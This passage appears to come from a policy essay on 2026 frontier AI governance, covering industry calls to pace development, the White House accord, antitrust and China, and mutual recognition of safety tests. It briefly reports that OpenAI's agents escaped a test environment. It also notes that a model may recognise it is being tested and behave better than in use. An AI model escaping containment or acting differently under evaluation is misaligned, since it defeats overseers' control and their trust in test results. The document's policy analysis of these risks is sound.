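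### The calls to slow down

Some of the same companies asked for more government involvement in 2026. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development, the first leading developer to do so, according to Axios. It had disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Later that month Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance on AI rules to President Trump and other leaders at a G7 lunch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that the lunch produced nothing binding, though Canada backed the idea.

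By mid-July the heads of all three companies had published plans. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about how much power Washington should have (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would test the most advanced models (PYMNTS, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*).

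On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, employees of competing developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports over 1,200 the day after publication, including senior executives. The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing development if systems became too powerful to manage safely, but they did not ask for a pause.

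OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected the world to need to pace AI development at some point, and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government" on the tools for doing so.

Amodei developed the idea in two essays. The first, in September, proposed three steps: evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, joint work by democratic governments and industry to control the pace, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. The second, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines American legislation with five elements:

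- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people in control
- powers to pace the frontier

The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This worry corresponds to the fear of being the only one to test in the game, so the plan needs other governments to join, above all China.

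*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios article. Sacks's underlying worry is reasonable, although a proposal alone is not capture. Embedded evaluators and waiting periods would burden a newcomer at the frontier more than they would burden Anthropic.

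### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, put part of this agenda into practice through voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

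The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors should apply. That may be only a matter of timing, but it makes the first audits hard to compare. The accord also has no legal force, and all six companies are American. Its main value to other governments could be avoiding duplicate work, since one audit could serve both the accord and the EU code if it covers what the code requires outside evaluators to examine. If the auditors check only whether a company has a safety team and written procedures, European officials would still need tests of the models themselves.

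The administration also does more at home than its message to the G20 implied. Lau and colleagues describe how OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models for about two weeks at the administration's request, while the Commerce Department's AI centre ran more safety tests. A White House official insisted that the company needed no permission. In June the government had briefly barred foreign access to two Anthropic models, even for close allies. A foreign safety institute that depended on those models would have had to wait.

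### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to develop products more slowly risk breaking antitrust law, which normally treats an agreement to limit output as harmful to customers. AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning that incumbents were trying to protect themselves from competitors.

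A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, so some coordination may be necessary. But an antitrust exemption that lets the companies decide when to slow down, for how long and who must take part would let them protect their prices and market shares. It would be safer for a public body to set the conditions and end the slowdown. Sharing information about dangers needs much less legal protection than a joint slowdown. A bipartisan bill from July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, deals only with how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models.

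An American antitrust exemption would also leave the companies exposed in the EU and South Korea, which enforce their own competition laws. A worldwide slowdown would need agreement from both, and the companies would have to lobby each for it. It would be unusual for foreign companies to ask a host government to help limit their own products.

### China's proposals

China has been offering an alternative. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, list three proposals that favour working through multilateral bodies: a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a capacity-building plan in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. They argue that these proposals have won China support in developing countries, and that Chinese standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to sell abroad and harder for American ones. American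 associations promote American-friendly rules for the same commercial reason.

Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in multilateral forums and shape the outcome, but they warn that Chinese officials have so far seen model safety mainly as a matter of protecting the regime. One Chinese benchmark scores models on "sensitive politics", including territorial questions. A shared test for bioweapons risk might still be possible, because neither government wants terrorists to get help making such weapons, but most democracies would not accept a test that also covered political content.

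China also endorsed the Carolina Principles, but nine days later a Chinese state portal carried a commentary titled *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* ("The 'Carolina Principles' hide America's self-interested calculations"; 申, 2026). Practical steps may be more promising than shared principles. Amodei welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Two governments can use a hotline without agreeing on a compute threshold or changing their domestic laws.

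### What the same companies want at home and abroad

| Company | In the United States, 2026 | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants mandatory testing and speed limits; backs successively stronger state bills | Signed the EU code; proposed a US-led alliance at the G7 |
| OpenAI | Supports tools for pacing; wants states to adopt a common baseline | Signed the EU code; asked Germany for a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act |
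| Google | Hassabis wants a US-led body to test models | Signed the EU code, after asking to make discrimination an optional risk; Hassabis urged the G20 to set up testing |
| Meta | Agreed to a safety team and an outside auditor | Refused the EU code; asked the EU to pause the whole Act |
| Nvidia | Agreed to a safety team and an outside auditor | Huang urged governments to regulate only actual harm |

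Anthropic looks the most consistent, though its alliance would still be American-led. Meta's positions differ the most, since it accepted voluntary commitments in Washington and rejected a voluntary code in Brussels. However, the EU code helps companies show that they comply with a law that carries fines, while the Washington accord has no such law behind it.

The contrast is sharper between companies and their associations. In July OpenAI supported work on pacing the most advanced AI. In August BSA, an association OpenAI belongs to, urged Korea to hold back its notice on safety duties for the largest systems. OpenAI may not have asked for that or agreed with it, but a Korean official reading both statements would not know which one expressed OpenAI's view.

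The simplest explanation for the pattern is that companies prefer one strong, familiar regulator to several unfamiliar ones. Part of the industry wanted formal rules at home because it had come to dislike improvised ones. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives told Politico the administration's case-by-case approach was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. A US-led system would also give American companies the most influence over its design. If Europe will have to follow the American lead, as Sebastian Mallaby argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), lobbying in Washington may shape AI safety in Europe more than lobbying in Brussels does.

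Sincere concern about safety could also explain the companies' calls for testing, and the dates are consistent with this. Most of those calls came after models had begun finding serious security flaws, while much of the European lobbying dates from 2022 to 2025. A fair test would be whether the companies now support in Seoul and Brussels the same measures they request from Congress.

### Safety exceptions in trade agreements

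Trade agreements could state that governments may require safety tests, incident reports and secure inspection of frontier models. The existing exceptions to source-code clauses do not clearly cover routine inspection for every kind of risk.

A better-worded exception would protect a regulator from a legal challenge, but not from a Section 301 tariff, which Washington can impose even if no agreement has been broken. To remove the penalty in the game, Washington would have to promise not to retaliate against genuine safety rules. It has some reason to agree, since members of Congress have proposed testing models before deployment, and such a rule would probably have to cover Chinese and French models too. Governments might abuse the exception to protect local developers, so it should apply only to rules that treat equally risky models alike.

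### Disclosure and shared records

American lobbying reports cover contacts with American officials, so they don't have to include what a company asks of a ministry in Seoul. Congress could require large developers to list the foreign rules they try to influence and publish their written submissions. Companies could do this without waiting for a law, and could also say where they disagree with their industry associations. Publishing the submissions would take little work because they are already written. Disclosure would not reveal private meetings, and some lobbying might move into them.

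Governments could make those submissions easier to compare by publishing them in a common format. Each record would need to list the sender, its parent company and headquarters, the article concerned, the change requested and whether the final rule adopted it. The safety institutes' network could keep the records on frontier models. Researchers could then see whether a company supported outside testing in California and opposed it in Korea, and officials could ask the company why. Privacy law and confidential business information would leave gaps, as they already do in Canada and Australia, but the most important senders here are a few dozen companies and associations, not private citizens.

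### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts a test run by another. For frontier models, governments would first agree on what to test, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. They would then approve each other's testing bodies and set up a secure way to share results. A developer would have its model tested once, and each government would still decide for itself whether the result was acceptable. Fewer organizations would also have sensitive access to the model.

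Of the four remedies, this one makes the most use of what companies already want. If shared tests save each country 0.5 in the game when both require them, joint testing is worth 2.5, and country A would start testing if it were more than 40% sure that B would too, down from 50%. The Chapel Hill statement offers a modest opening for this. The G20 ministers saw potential for AI tools to "minimize duplicative testing" and compare safety data, but they were writing about standards in many sectors and made no commitment on frontier models.

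The main danger is that developers would take their models to the most lenient tester. Governments could guard against this by letting any member repeat a test and by suspending recognition of a body whose results could not be reproduced. They would also have to update tests as models improve, and judge whether a model had recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than it would in use. The safety institutes are probably the best place to start, because they have already tested models together. But their work has depended on companies granting access, and recognition would be of little use to a government if developers could turn its testers away.
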